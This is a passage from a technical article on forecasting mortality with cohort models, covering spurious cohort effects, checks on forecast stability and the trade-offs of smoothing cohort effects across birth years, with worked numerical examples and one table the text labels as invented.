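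Their remedy is an extra constraint that the cohort effects have no linear trend across birth years. With the strictest stopping rule, this cut the fitting time from 40 minutes to 53 seconds, and the starting values then made almost no difference. The log-likelihood fell by 21, which would be statistically significant in a formal test, but the fitted death rates hardly changed. For American men, whose k_t is less linear, the log-likelihood fell by about 1,400, so the fits with and without the constraint were no longer nearly equivalent.

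The constraint did not remove the model's sensitivity to the choice of data. The estimates still looked very different when the data started in 1981 instead of 1961. Setting w_x to 1 helped much more. The estimates then changed little across most choices of ages and years, although they were still unstable when the model was fitted to all ages from 1981 on. With the extra constraint and ages 60 to 89, they were stable even with data from 1981 on.

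The simpler version also fits past data almost as well. With the constraint in place, setting w_x to 1 lowered the log-likelihood by about 400. Making b_x constant as well, which gives the plain age-period-cohort model, lowered it by roughly another 5,600. Letting period effects vary by age therefore improves the fit much more than letting cohort effects vary by age.

These tests check the stability of the estimates rather than the forecasts, and one can be stable when the other is not. As with the exact identification problem, a spurious linear trend in the cohort effects can make forecasts less reliable, mainly for new cohorts.

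### Spurious cohort effects

A cohort term can also be stable without measuring anything about generations. Barnett Waddingham's *Solvency II*, which summarises research that the actuary Jon Palin presented in 2016, explains how this happens in the plain age-period-cohort model. Death rates improve at different speeds at different ages, but the model has no term for these differences, so the fitted period and cohort effects reproduce them.

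Suppose that there are no cohort effects, and that death rates fall by 3% a year at age 60 and 1% a year at age 80, with a steady gradient in between. The log rate then contains the product 0.001·x·t. Because c = t − x,

x·t = (x² + t² − c²) ÷ 2

so curved age, period and cohort effects reproduce the pattern exactly. On a chart, each generation appears to gain more than the last.

The errors begin in the forecast, because the forecaster extends the period effects in a straight line from their latest yearly change while the cohort effects already estimated keep curving downwards. The forecast rate of improvement therefore rises by 0.1 percentage points every year. At age 80 it reaches 3% a year after twenty years, when the true rate is still 1%, and the forecast death rate is almost a fifth too low. Lee-Carter would handle this case correctly, because its b_x can differ by age.

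Barnett Waddingham reports that the model's best estimate of future improvement was more extreme than a 1-in-200 outcome from the Cairns-Blake-Dowd model. British regulators nevertheless used the model as one of their benchmarks for insurers' capital. The same flaw may have helped the age-period-cohort model perform best in some of the 30-year tests described earlier, since men's mortality did start to fall faster in later decades.

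Errors in the data can create false cohort effects too. Statistical offices often estimate exposure as if births were spread evenly through the year. Births in Britain surged after the First World War, so this assumption fails for people born around 1920, and the error appears along their diagonal of the mortality table as they age. *The cohort effects that never were* (2020) finds that when modellers use corrected tables, the likelihood falls for models with a cohort term and rises for Lee-Carter, which can reverse their ranking. Real cohort effects remain after the correction.

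Sweeting and Zhao's results suggest that the effect on fit can be large. They found sudden jumps in the cohort effects for 1919 and 1920, and smaller ones for 1947 to 1949. They then replaced the separate cohort effects with up to three birth years at which the pattern of mortality changes. Even with three, the model fitted much worse than one with a free cohort term, and Sweeting and Zhao name the 1919 and 1920 cohorts as a key reason.

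The diagonal band around 1920 that both Wong and Valdez and Fung and colleagues found in England and Wales may therefore be partly an error in the tables. An out-of-sample test might not expose the error, because if it continues in the held-back years, a model with a cohort term will predict it and score better.

#### How to spot them

Hunt and Blake recommend adding the cohort term last. The modeller first adds age-period terms one at a time, checking after each whether the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters. The modeller also plots the remaining errors on a grid of age and year and tests whether neighbouring errors are correlated. Cohort effects are added only when no age or period pattern remains. Deciding when to stop adding age-period terms takes judgement, but this order prevents the cohort term from fitting patterns that a second period effect would describe better.

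Three further checks take little work. If the cohort effects form one smooth arc across all birth years, the modeller can refit with a second period effect and see whether the arc disappears. The modeller can also fit ages 40 to 64 and ages 65 to 89 separately, since a real cohort effect should appear in both fits. The modeller has to compare the bends in the effects, because their slopes depend on the constraint. Finally, the modeller can simulate deaths from a fitted age-period model, which has no cohort effects, and fit the cohort model to them. Any cohort effects in that fit are spurious, and their size helps the modeller judge how far to trust the effects estimated from real data.

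### A procedure for checking forecasts

The following procedure tests accuracy and stability together.

1. Choose an age-period benchmark that differs from the cohort model only in lacking the cohort term. If one period effect describes the data badly, give both models a second.
2. Write down the ages, horizons, error measure and treatment of 2020 and 2021 before fitting anything.
3. Fit both models to data ending in 1985, 1986 and so on up to 2004. Each time, use only data up to the jump-off year, including when choosing constraints and extrapolation methods.
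4. Run each fit from several starting values. If the forecasts differ, record the spread.
5. Apply the same starting adjustment to both models, or to neither.
6. Score the forecasts separately by how many years of data the model had on each cohort at the jump-off year.
7. For fixed targets, such as the death rate at 70 in 2015, record how far and in which direction each forecast moves when a year is added.

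The intercept correction matters because models often miss the last observed death rates by different amounts. If only one forecast is corrected, the test partly measures the difference in starting points, especially for forecasts one or two years ahead. Running the whole test with and without the correction shows how much the correction affects the results.

Each jump-off year in step 3 allows a 15-year forecast that ends before the pandemic. Later jump-off years or longer horizons need a rule for handling 2020 and 2021. A forecast that starts from either year with an intercept correction carries pandemic mortality into every future year. The pandemic can also distort estimates for the youngest cohorts. In a table that starts at age 25 and ends in 2021, for example, people born in 1996 are observed only in 2021. A reasonable rule is to give both years no weight in the fitting, never start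 a forecast from them, and report their errors separately. A modeller who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can choose one that favours a particular model.

The next table shows why step 6 is worth doing. **All its errors and revisions are invented.** Each hypothetical forecast covers ages 25 to 84 over 20 years, or 1,200 age-year cells.

| Years of data on the cohort | Cells | Error, cohort model | Error, benchmark | Yearly revision, cohort model | Yearly revision, benchmark |
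|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (new cohorts) | 210 | 24% | 15% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 1–9 | 180 | 16% | 14% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10–19 | 200 | 11% | 13% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 or more | 610 | 8% | 12% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| All | 1,200 | 12.5% | 13.0% | 2.3% | 1.4% |

In the table's rows, the cohort model is more accurate and more stable for cohorts with at least 20 years of data, but far worse on both measures for new cohorts. Overall, it is slightly more accurate but much less stable, so a forecaster who looked only at the overall figures might reasonably reject it.

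Errors should be compared within each row, not down the columns, because new cohorts are always the youngest people in the forecast and their errors also reflect the small numbers of deaths at young ages. Years of data are also only a rough measure of information. Ten years of deaths at ages 25 to 34 provide less information about a generation than ten years at 60 to 69. With enough data, a forecaster could instead group cohorts by the number of deaths already recorded.

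The row that matters most depends on the user. Sweeting and Zhao point out that a pension scheme closed to new members has no future cohorts to forecast. In 2015, 51% of British defined-benefit schemes were closed to new members, and another 34% had also stopped existing members from building up further benefits.

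## When does smoothing across birth years help, and when does it mislead?

The youngest cohorts cause most of the instability in cohort models, because their effects are estimated from few deaths. Many modellers therefore smooth across birth years, requiring the effects of adjacent cohorts to be similar, so that the estimate for a cohort with few deaths also draws on data from neighbouring cohorts. This works well in the middle of the series, but beyond the last observed cohort the forecast comes almost entirely from the smoothing rule.

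### Why cohort effects are noisy at both ends

If we know the age and period effects, and deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of a cohort's log effect is about 1 ÷ √D, where D is the number of deaths recorded for that cohort. The standard error is 0.01 with 10,000 deaths, 0.10 with 100, and 0.50 with four. With four deaths, a typical error could make the cohort's risk look about 65% higher than it is.

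*A Bayesian approach to modelling and projecting cohort effects* (Hunt and Blake, 2021) uses data for British men aged 0 to 100 from 1950 to 2009. Men born in 1850 appear only once, at age 100, when very few were still alive. Men born in 1980 appear 30 times, but at ages when few people die. The paper does not estimate effects for the first and last ten birth years. *Projecting UK Mortality using Bayesian Generalised Additive Models* (Hilton, Dodd and colleagues, 2018) smooths the cohort effects and still finds the most uncertainty for the oldest and most recent cohorts.

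Noise in the estimates for the oldest cohorts does little direct harm because hardly anyone in them is still alive, although it can tilt a trend line fitted through all birth years. When the estimates for the youngest cohorts are noisy, the errors affect forecasts for people with most of their lives ahead of them.

### The main smoothing methods

#### Penalties

A modeller who fits cohort effects without smoothing maximises the log-likelihood, ℓ. A modeller who smooths them subtracts a penalty for bends:

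maximise ℓ − (λ/2) Σ (Δ²g_c)²

Here Δ²g_c is the second difference of the cohort effects. The effects are as noisy as before if λ is zero and form a straight line if it is very large.

The penalty matters most where there are few deaths. If we hold everything else fixed, the smoothed effect of a cohort in the middle of the series is approximately

(D × raw effect + 6λ × value implied by neighbours) ÷ (D + 6λ)

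With λ = 400, a cohort's own data get 81% of the weight if it has had 10,000 deaths, but only 4% if it has had 100. For the last cohort, the 6λ becomes λ, and the "value implied by neighbours" comes from extending the straight line through the two cohorts before it. If the last cohort has had ten deaths, that line gets 98% of the weight, so the cohort's estimate is almost entirely extrapolated even though it has data.

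Currie, Durban and Eilers, in *Smoothing and forecasting mortality rates*, apply such penalties to B-splines, short overlapping curves that add up to a longer one. They fitted 23 of them to the death rates of insured British men aged 65 from 1947 to 1999. The penalty reduced the fit to the equivalent of about six free parameters. This example smooths over calendar years, but the same method works over birth years.

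#### Random-walk priors

Bayesian modellers get the same result by assuming in advance that cohort effects change gradually. The two usual priors are:

- **First-order random walk:** g_c = g_(c−1) + e_c
- **Second-order random walk:** g_c = 2g_(c−1) − g_(c−2) + e_c

The shocks e_c are normal with mean zero and variance σ². In a first-order walk, each effect is likely to be near the previous one, while in a second-order walk, the change from one effect to the next is likely to be near the previous change.

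The logarithm of the second-order prior is a constant minus Σ(Δ²g_c)² ÷ (2σ²). This is the penalty above with λ = 1/σ², so λ = 400 corresponds to shocks with a standard deviation of 0.05. However, a Bayesian modeller usually estimates σ along with the other parameters, so the forecast intervals include the uncertainty about σ.

#### Kernels and two-dimensional splines

Other methods smooth the whole table of death rates. A kernel replaces each rate with a weighted average of the rates around it. Li, O'Hare and Vahid (2016), in *Two‐Dimensional Kernel Smoothing of Mortality Surface*, use weights from a two-dimensional normal curve and increase them along the diagonals, so that people born in the same year count for more. One formula with this property gives a cell that is i years of age and j calendar years away a weight proportional to

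exp(−(i² − 2ρij + j²) ÷ (2h²(1 − ρ²)))

where h sets the width and ρ the emphasis on the diagonal. With h = 2 and ρ = 0.8, the cell for the same cohort two years later gets 57% of the central cell's weight. A cell equally far away in the other diagonal direction, for people born four years earlier, gets less than 1%. With ρ = 0, both get 37%.

A two-dimensional spline builds the surface from overlapping hill-shaped functions spread across the table. Currie and colleagues used about 200 of these functions for a table of 4,770 cells, with one penalty across ages and another across calendar years. Basellini, Kjærgaard and Camarda (2020), in *An age-at-death distribution approach to forecast cohort mortality*, replaced calendar year with birth year. They gave future cells zero weight, which lets the modeller smooth cohorts with incomplete records alongside complete ones.

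#### How much to smooth, and what happens beyond the data

| Method | Usual way to choose the amount of smoothing | Central forecast for new cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| First-difference penalty or first-order walk | Information criterion, cross-validation or estimated σ | Stays at the last effect |
| Second-difference penalty or second-order walk | The same | Continues the last slope |
| Kernel | Width and diagonal weight, for example by cross-validation | None without a further model |
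| Spline over age and birth year | Information criterion, with one penalty for each direction | Depends on the penalty across birth years |

Currie et al. and Basellini et al. both choose λ with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances closeness of fit against the effective number of parameters. Currie et al. prefer it because two common alternatives tend to smooth too little.

These criteria favor smoothers that describe the existing data well, so they give little guidance on which kind of penalty to use in a forecast. When Currie and colleagues changed the order of the penalty for age 65, the fitted curve hardly changed within the data. Beyond the data, however, a first-order penalty gave a constant, a second-order penalty a straight line, and a third-order penalty a quadratic curve.

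Testing forecasts against later years can help with this choice, but a single test can mislead. Currie and colleagues fitted insured men's death rates for 1947 to 1974 and forecast the rates for 1975 to 1999. With a second-order penalty, their forecasts for ages above 50 were generally too high, though the actual rates stayed within the 95% intervals. A third-order penalty would have matched the later rates at age 65 very well, but they rejected it because it gave implausible results over fifty years. *Probabilistic Mortality Forecasting with Varying Age-Specific Survival Improvements* (2013) reports that a second-order penalty gave the best retrospective forecasts. Both results concern trends over calendar time, so they are only indirect evidence about birth years.

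### A small slope and a large forecast

Suppose an age-cohort model gives smoothed log effects of 0.10 and 0.16 for the last two observed cohorts. A forecaster using a first-order walk holds all new cohorts at 0.16. With a second-order walk, the effect keeps rising by 0.06 per birth year and reaches 0.76 ten cohorts later. That cohort's death rate at any given age is then exp(0.60) = 1.82 times that of the last observed cohort. After twenty cohorts, the ratio is 3.3.

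A difference of a few deaths can produce such a slope. Suppose the model expects ten deaths in each of the last five cohorts if their risks are equal, and the recorded numbers are 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11. A straight line fitted to these cohorts rises by 0.06 per birth year. If two of the 50 deaths had occurred in the older cohorts instead of the younger ones, every count could have been 10 and the slope zero. The standard error of the slope is 0.10, so the data are consistent with anything from a steep fall to a steep rise.

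This calculation assumes the penalty is light enough that the last five cohorts determine their own slope. A heavier penalty would tie the slope to older cohorts with many more deaths. The forecast would be steadier, but it would assume that whatever changed risk between those older generations is still changing it at the same pace.

A first-order walk avoids the runaway slope, but in a model with age, period and cohort terms, the forecast for new cohorts depends on how the modeller divided the straight-line trend, which is the fault described earlier. Hilton and colleagues, for example, use first-order steps for the cohort effects and fix the effect of the most recent cohort at zero to identify the model. This constraint is why their central forecast gives new cohorts an effect close to zero.

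### Evidence that smoothing improves forecasts

Li and colleagues tested their diagonal kernel on a range of developed countries. In most cases, it fitted past data and forecast later rates better than several well-known mortality models. This supports smoothing along diagonals, but not conclusively, because the kernel differed from those models in more than its treatment of birth year. Comparing the same kernel with and without the extra diagonal weight would show how much the cohort pattern contributed.

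More recent evidence comes from forecasts of whole generations. In a 2022 talk, *Lee-Carter Cohort Mortality Forecasts*, Ugofilippo Basellini set out the shortcomings of reading each generation's future off the diagonal of a calendar-year forecast, and adapted the Lee-Carter model to data arranged by birth cohort. Basellini and Camarda (2025), in *Forecasting cohort mortality*, then compared four methods on years held back from the models:

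- the diagonal of an ordinary Lee-Carter forecast
- two versions of Lee-Carter fitted to birth cohorts
- Cohort Constrained P-splines (CCP-splines), a smooth surface over age and birth year that also has to satisfy demographic constraints

In eight populations from Australia, France, Sweden and the United States, CCP-splines forecast better than the other three methods. They also fit the data more closely, with less bias and more reliable estimates of uncertainty.

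Two of the losing methods also used birth year, so birth year alone can't explain the result. The gain must come from the smooth surface, the constraints or both, and the comparison does not separate them. The constraints may matter a good deal, since they limit the runaway extrapolation that a penalty alone permits. In the earlier back-test by Andrade and colleagues, a constrained smooth surface over age and calendar time was the most accurate method for the leading country, even though it had no cohort term.

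Smoothing also seems to make estimates steadier. Hilton and colleagues fitted their model to British data for 1961 to 2013 and again without the last ten years. The cohort effects changed fairly little, especially in the middle of the series. They did not fit an unsmoothed version, so it is unclear how much of this stability came from smoothing.

Stable effects did not guarantee good forecasts at every age. When Hilton and colleagues forecast 2004 to 2013 from the shorter data set, most actual death rates fell within the 90% intervals, but those of men aged about 15 to 40 did not, because their mortality dropped much faster than in the earlier data. Men of those ages in 2013 were born between 1973 and 1998, so all their cohorts were in the data by 2003, but only at ages up to 30. Smoothing those records could not predict the faster decline, which came later.

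Work by Fung and colleagues suggests that forecasters can check whether there is a cohort pattern worth smoothing by making small changes to the cohort term. If these produce large changes in the forecasts for observed cohorts, the forecaster may do better without the term. Fung and colleagues compared a cohort effect of equal strength at all ages with one whose strength varied by age. The two versions gave similar forecasts in the British and Italian data, where the cohort pattern was strong, but could differ substantially in the United States, where it was weak.

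### Where smoothing misleads

#### A sudden fall in exposure

A second-order walk does worst when a hazard disappears. Suppose that an occupational disease becomes 3% more common with each birth year up to 1950, and that a new law halves the risk for everyone born later. Few of the younger workers have died yet, so the forecaster continues the trend. The forecast for people born in 1960 is then 1.34 times the 1950 level, but the true rate is half that level, so the forecast is 2.7 times the true rate. Holding the effect at its 1950 level still gives twice the true rate.

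Sartore and colleagues used second-order random walks for the age, period and cohort effects in their projections of Italian mesothelioma deaths. They acknowledged that this prior risks oversmoothing, but preferred it to a first-order walk partly because it works with second differences. The data determine these differences, so the forecast does not depend on how the trend is arbitrarily divided among the three effects.

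The risk is probably smaller in Italy than in the example above. Italian asbestos consumption peaked between 1970 and 1980 and then declined gradually until the 1992 ban, so exposure did not fall abruptly from one generation to the next. Sartore and colleagues also note that most of the cohort effects in their projections are for generations already observed.

In their figures, corrected male deaths rose by 33% from 1995–1999 to 2000–2004, while the model's fitted number rose by 23%. Smoothing may have helped here, because Italy changed its classification of causes of death at about that time and part of the jump may have been an artefact. If the jump was real, the model understated it.

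Grouping the data also smooths them. The main analysis used five-year age groups and five-year periods, so each birth cohort covered ten years and overlapped with the next. When the team repeated the analysis with single years of age, the projections were broadly consistent with the main results but more jagged, and the male peak began by 2017 instead of occurring in 2020–2024.

#### An abrupt break between birth years

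A squared penalty is smaller for a gradual bend than for a sharp one. Suppose the slope of the cohort effects changes by 0.10. If the whole change occurs at one birth year, its square is 0.01. If it is spread over five birth years in steps of 0.02, the squares add up to 0.002. The smoother therefore spreads the bend out unless the data include enough deaths to outweigh the penalty.

Smoothing across birth years usually introduces little error for well-observed cohorts. Suppose mortality falls by 2% per birth year and then abruptly stops falling, as it did for Americans born around 1947. A five-cohort moving average is wrong by at most 1.2%, at the break. This error would matter little to a pension fund, but a researcher trying to date the cause of the break would lose valuable detail.

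The error is much larger when the break lies near the end of the data. If the data include only two or three cohorts after the fall stopped, a heavy penalty can make the forecast continue the old slope. The forecast is then 18% too low ten cohorts later.

One alternative is a lasso-type penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares. The penalty for a bend of 0.10 is then the same whether the bend is sharp or gradual, so the smoother can keep a few sharp bends. Dokumentov and Hyndman (2022) use such penalties in a model that adds smooth cohort and period effects to a smooth surface over age and time. They compare it with existing methods by cross-validation. They aim to smooth past death rates, so the comparison does not show whether the method forecasts new cohorts better.

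#### A calendar-year shock

Smoothing along diagonals can also spread a shock into years when it did not occur. Suppose an epidemic raises every log death rate by 0.20 in 2020 only. The modeller averages each cohort's log rates over five years, with weights in the ratio 1:2:4:2:1. The smoothed table shows an excess of only 0.08 in 2020, but also 0.04 in 2019 and 2021. If the data end in 2021, the average for that year has no later years to include, so its excess is 0.057 and the forecast starts about 6% too high.

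The youngest cohorts are affected most if the model has no period term. In a table that starts at age 25 and ends in 2020, people born in 1993, 1994 and 1995 have three, two and one years of data, including the epidemic year, so their average excesses are about 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20. Extending this trend to later cohorts would forecast rapidly worsening mortality because of a one-year epidemic.

Hilton and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving the period effects unsmoothed, reasoning that weather and disease outbreaks do not change gradually from year to year. This works for shocks that affect all ages about equally. *Smooth models of mortality with period shocks* (2010) handles shocks that affect some ages more than others by adding a separate smooth curve over age for each calendar year, and illustrates the method with Swedish data. A wave of overdoses among young adults could then appear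 as a change at those ages in those years, so the cohort effects would absorb less of it.

#### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

Forecasters often fit the cohort effects first and then treat them as known when projecting the series. According to Hunt and Blake, this makes the uncertainty jump at the boundary between observed and new cohorts. The forecaster knows almost as little about someone born in the last observed year as about someone born a year later, yet the first person's lifelong risk appears precisely known and the second's uncertain.

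Second-order walks can have the opposite fault, producing very wide forecast intervals. If the shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.02 and we know the last two effects exactly, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 2.2 times the central forecast for a cohort ten years later, and from 0.12 to 8.2 times for one twenty years later. With a first-order walk and shocks of the same size, the ten-year interval runs from 0.88 to 1.13 times the central forecast.

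Neither interval width is right in general, because a first-order random walk leaves out the possibility of a lasting trend and a second-order one allows trends to grow stronger indefinitely.

### Three remedies

#### Cut-offs based on known exposure

If forecasters know when a hazard ended, they can use that date instead of extending the cohort effects. In the British mesothelioma forecasts, this meant leaving out men born after 1966. In the example of the law that halved a risk, a forecaster who knew the law's likely effect could set the new cohorts' risk at half the 1950 level and avoid the error.

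This requires both a date and an estimate of the remaining risk. In Italy, where asbestos use declined gradually, any single cut-off year would be somewhat arbitrary. Deaths from all causes usually have no such date, because no one hazard accounts for most of the differences between generations.

#### Piecewise-linear cohort effects

Sweeting and Zhao allow sharp changes between generations at a few birth years and none elsewhere. They start from the Cairns-Blake-Dowd model, which uses a straight line across ages, and let that line bend at the ages certain birth cohorts have reached. Each bend therefore moves up one year of age every calendar year.

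The bends are found by testing one at every birth year in turn, keeping the one that improves the fit most, and repeating the search with that bend in place. For men aged 60 to 89 in England and Wales from 1961 to 2013, this gave bends at the 1900, 1932 and 1920 cohorts, in that order.

The 1920 break is doubtful because the population figures for the 1919 and 1920 cohorts are probably wrong. When Sweeting and Zhao gave these two cohorts their own parameters and searched again, the three breaks fell at 1900, 1927 and 1934.

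| Model | Parameters | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No cohort effects | 106 | 37,688 |
| Three breaks | 188 | 30,586 |
| Two breaks, 1919 and 1920 separate | 160 | 22,789 |
| Three breaks, 1919 and 1920 separate | 187 | 22,705 |
| A free effect for each cohort | 180 | 21,323 |

Treating two cohorts separately closed 85% of the gap between the three-break model and the model with free cohort effects. Removing known data errors before smoothing is therefore worthwhile, since a smoother would otherwise spread them to neighbouring cohorts.

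The free model still fits better, and the three-break version has slightly more parameters, so the case for piecewise-linear effects rests on the two-break version. Sweeting and Zhao compare how well the models fit, not how well they forecast. Their search for breaks is also least useful for the youngest cohorts, where forecasters need it most. The youngest break they found, at the 1934 cohort, had 20 years of data behind it, and a break among cohorts with few deaths would be very hard to find. A forecaster who extends the last straight segment to new cohorts assumes that no further break occurs.

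#### Shrinking towards a mean

Hunt and Blake weight each cohort's estimated effect by the share of its members who have already died. If this share is W, their expected lifelong effect is

W × estimate so far + (1 − W) × value expected from the previous cohort

In the simplest version, the expected value is a fraction ρ of the previous cohort's effect, so without new evidence the effects gradually return to zero. Suppose ρ is 0.9, the previous cohort's effect is 0.04, and the estimate for a young cohort, 5% of whose members have died, is 0.16. The expected lifelong effect is then 0.05 × 0.16 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.042, about a quarter of the raw estimate.

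For new cohorts, W is zero. Even if the last effect really were 0.16, it would shrink to 0.056 ten cohorts later, compared with 0.16 under a first-order walk and 0.76 under a second-order one. The uncertainty also levels off. With shocks of 0.02, the 95% interval for a distant cohort never extends much beyond 9% either side of the mean.

Assuming that cohort effects return to zero would normally make the forecast depend on the modeller's choice of constraints. To avoid this, Hunt and Blake first fit a quadratic trend to the cohort effects and let the effects return to that trend. They then choose new constraints that make the trend zero, which moves it into the age and period effects without changing any forecast. They warn against dropping a trend that looks small or statistically insignificant, since its size depends on the constraints used to fit the model.

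The method changed the British results mainly for recent generations. For men born after 1950, the original estimates often lay outside the 95% interval for the lifelong effect. The fit to past data worsened only slightly, mostly at age zero, which suggests that the original effects for the youngest cohorts partly reflected infant mortality. The intervals widened gradually from older to younger cohorts, with no jump at the first new cohort.

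Shrinkage removes most of the cohort term's influence on forecasts for early adulthood. Only a few per cent of a generation have died by age 40, so the model gives almost no weight to that generation's observed mortality. This prevents spurious cohort effects, but it would also hide a real one, such as lasting harm to Americans born after 1970.

Shrinkage suits deaths from all causes better than mesothelioma. We can reasonably expect the next generation's general health not to differ wildly from that of earlier ones. But a forecaster who let mesothelioma risk return to its historical average would predict thousands of deaths among people who started work after the asbestos had gone. Hunt and Blake argue that shrinkage gives more plausible projections and more realistic intervals, but they did not hold back any years to test the accuracy of their forecasts.
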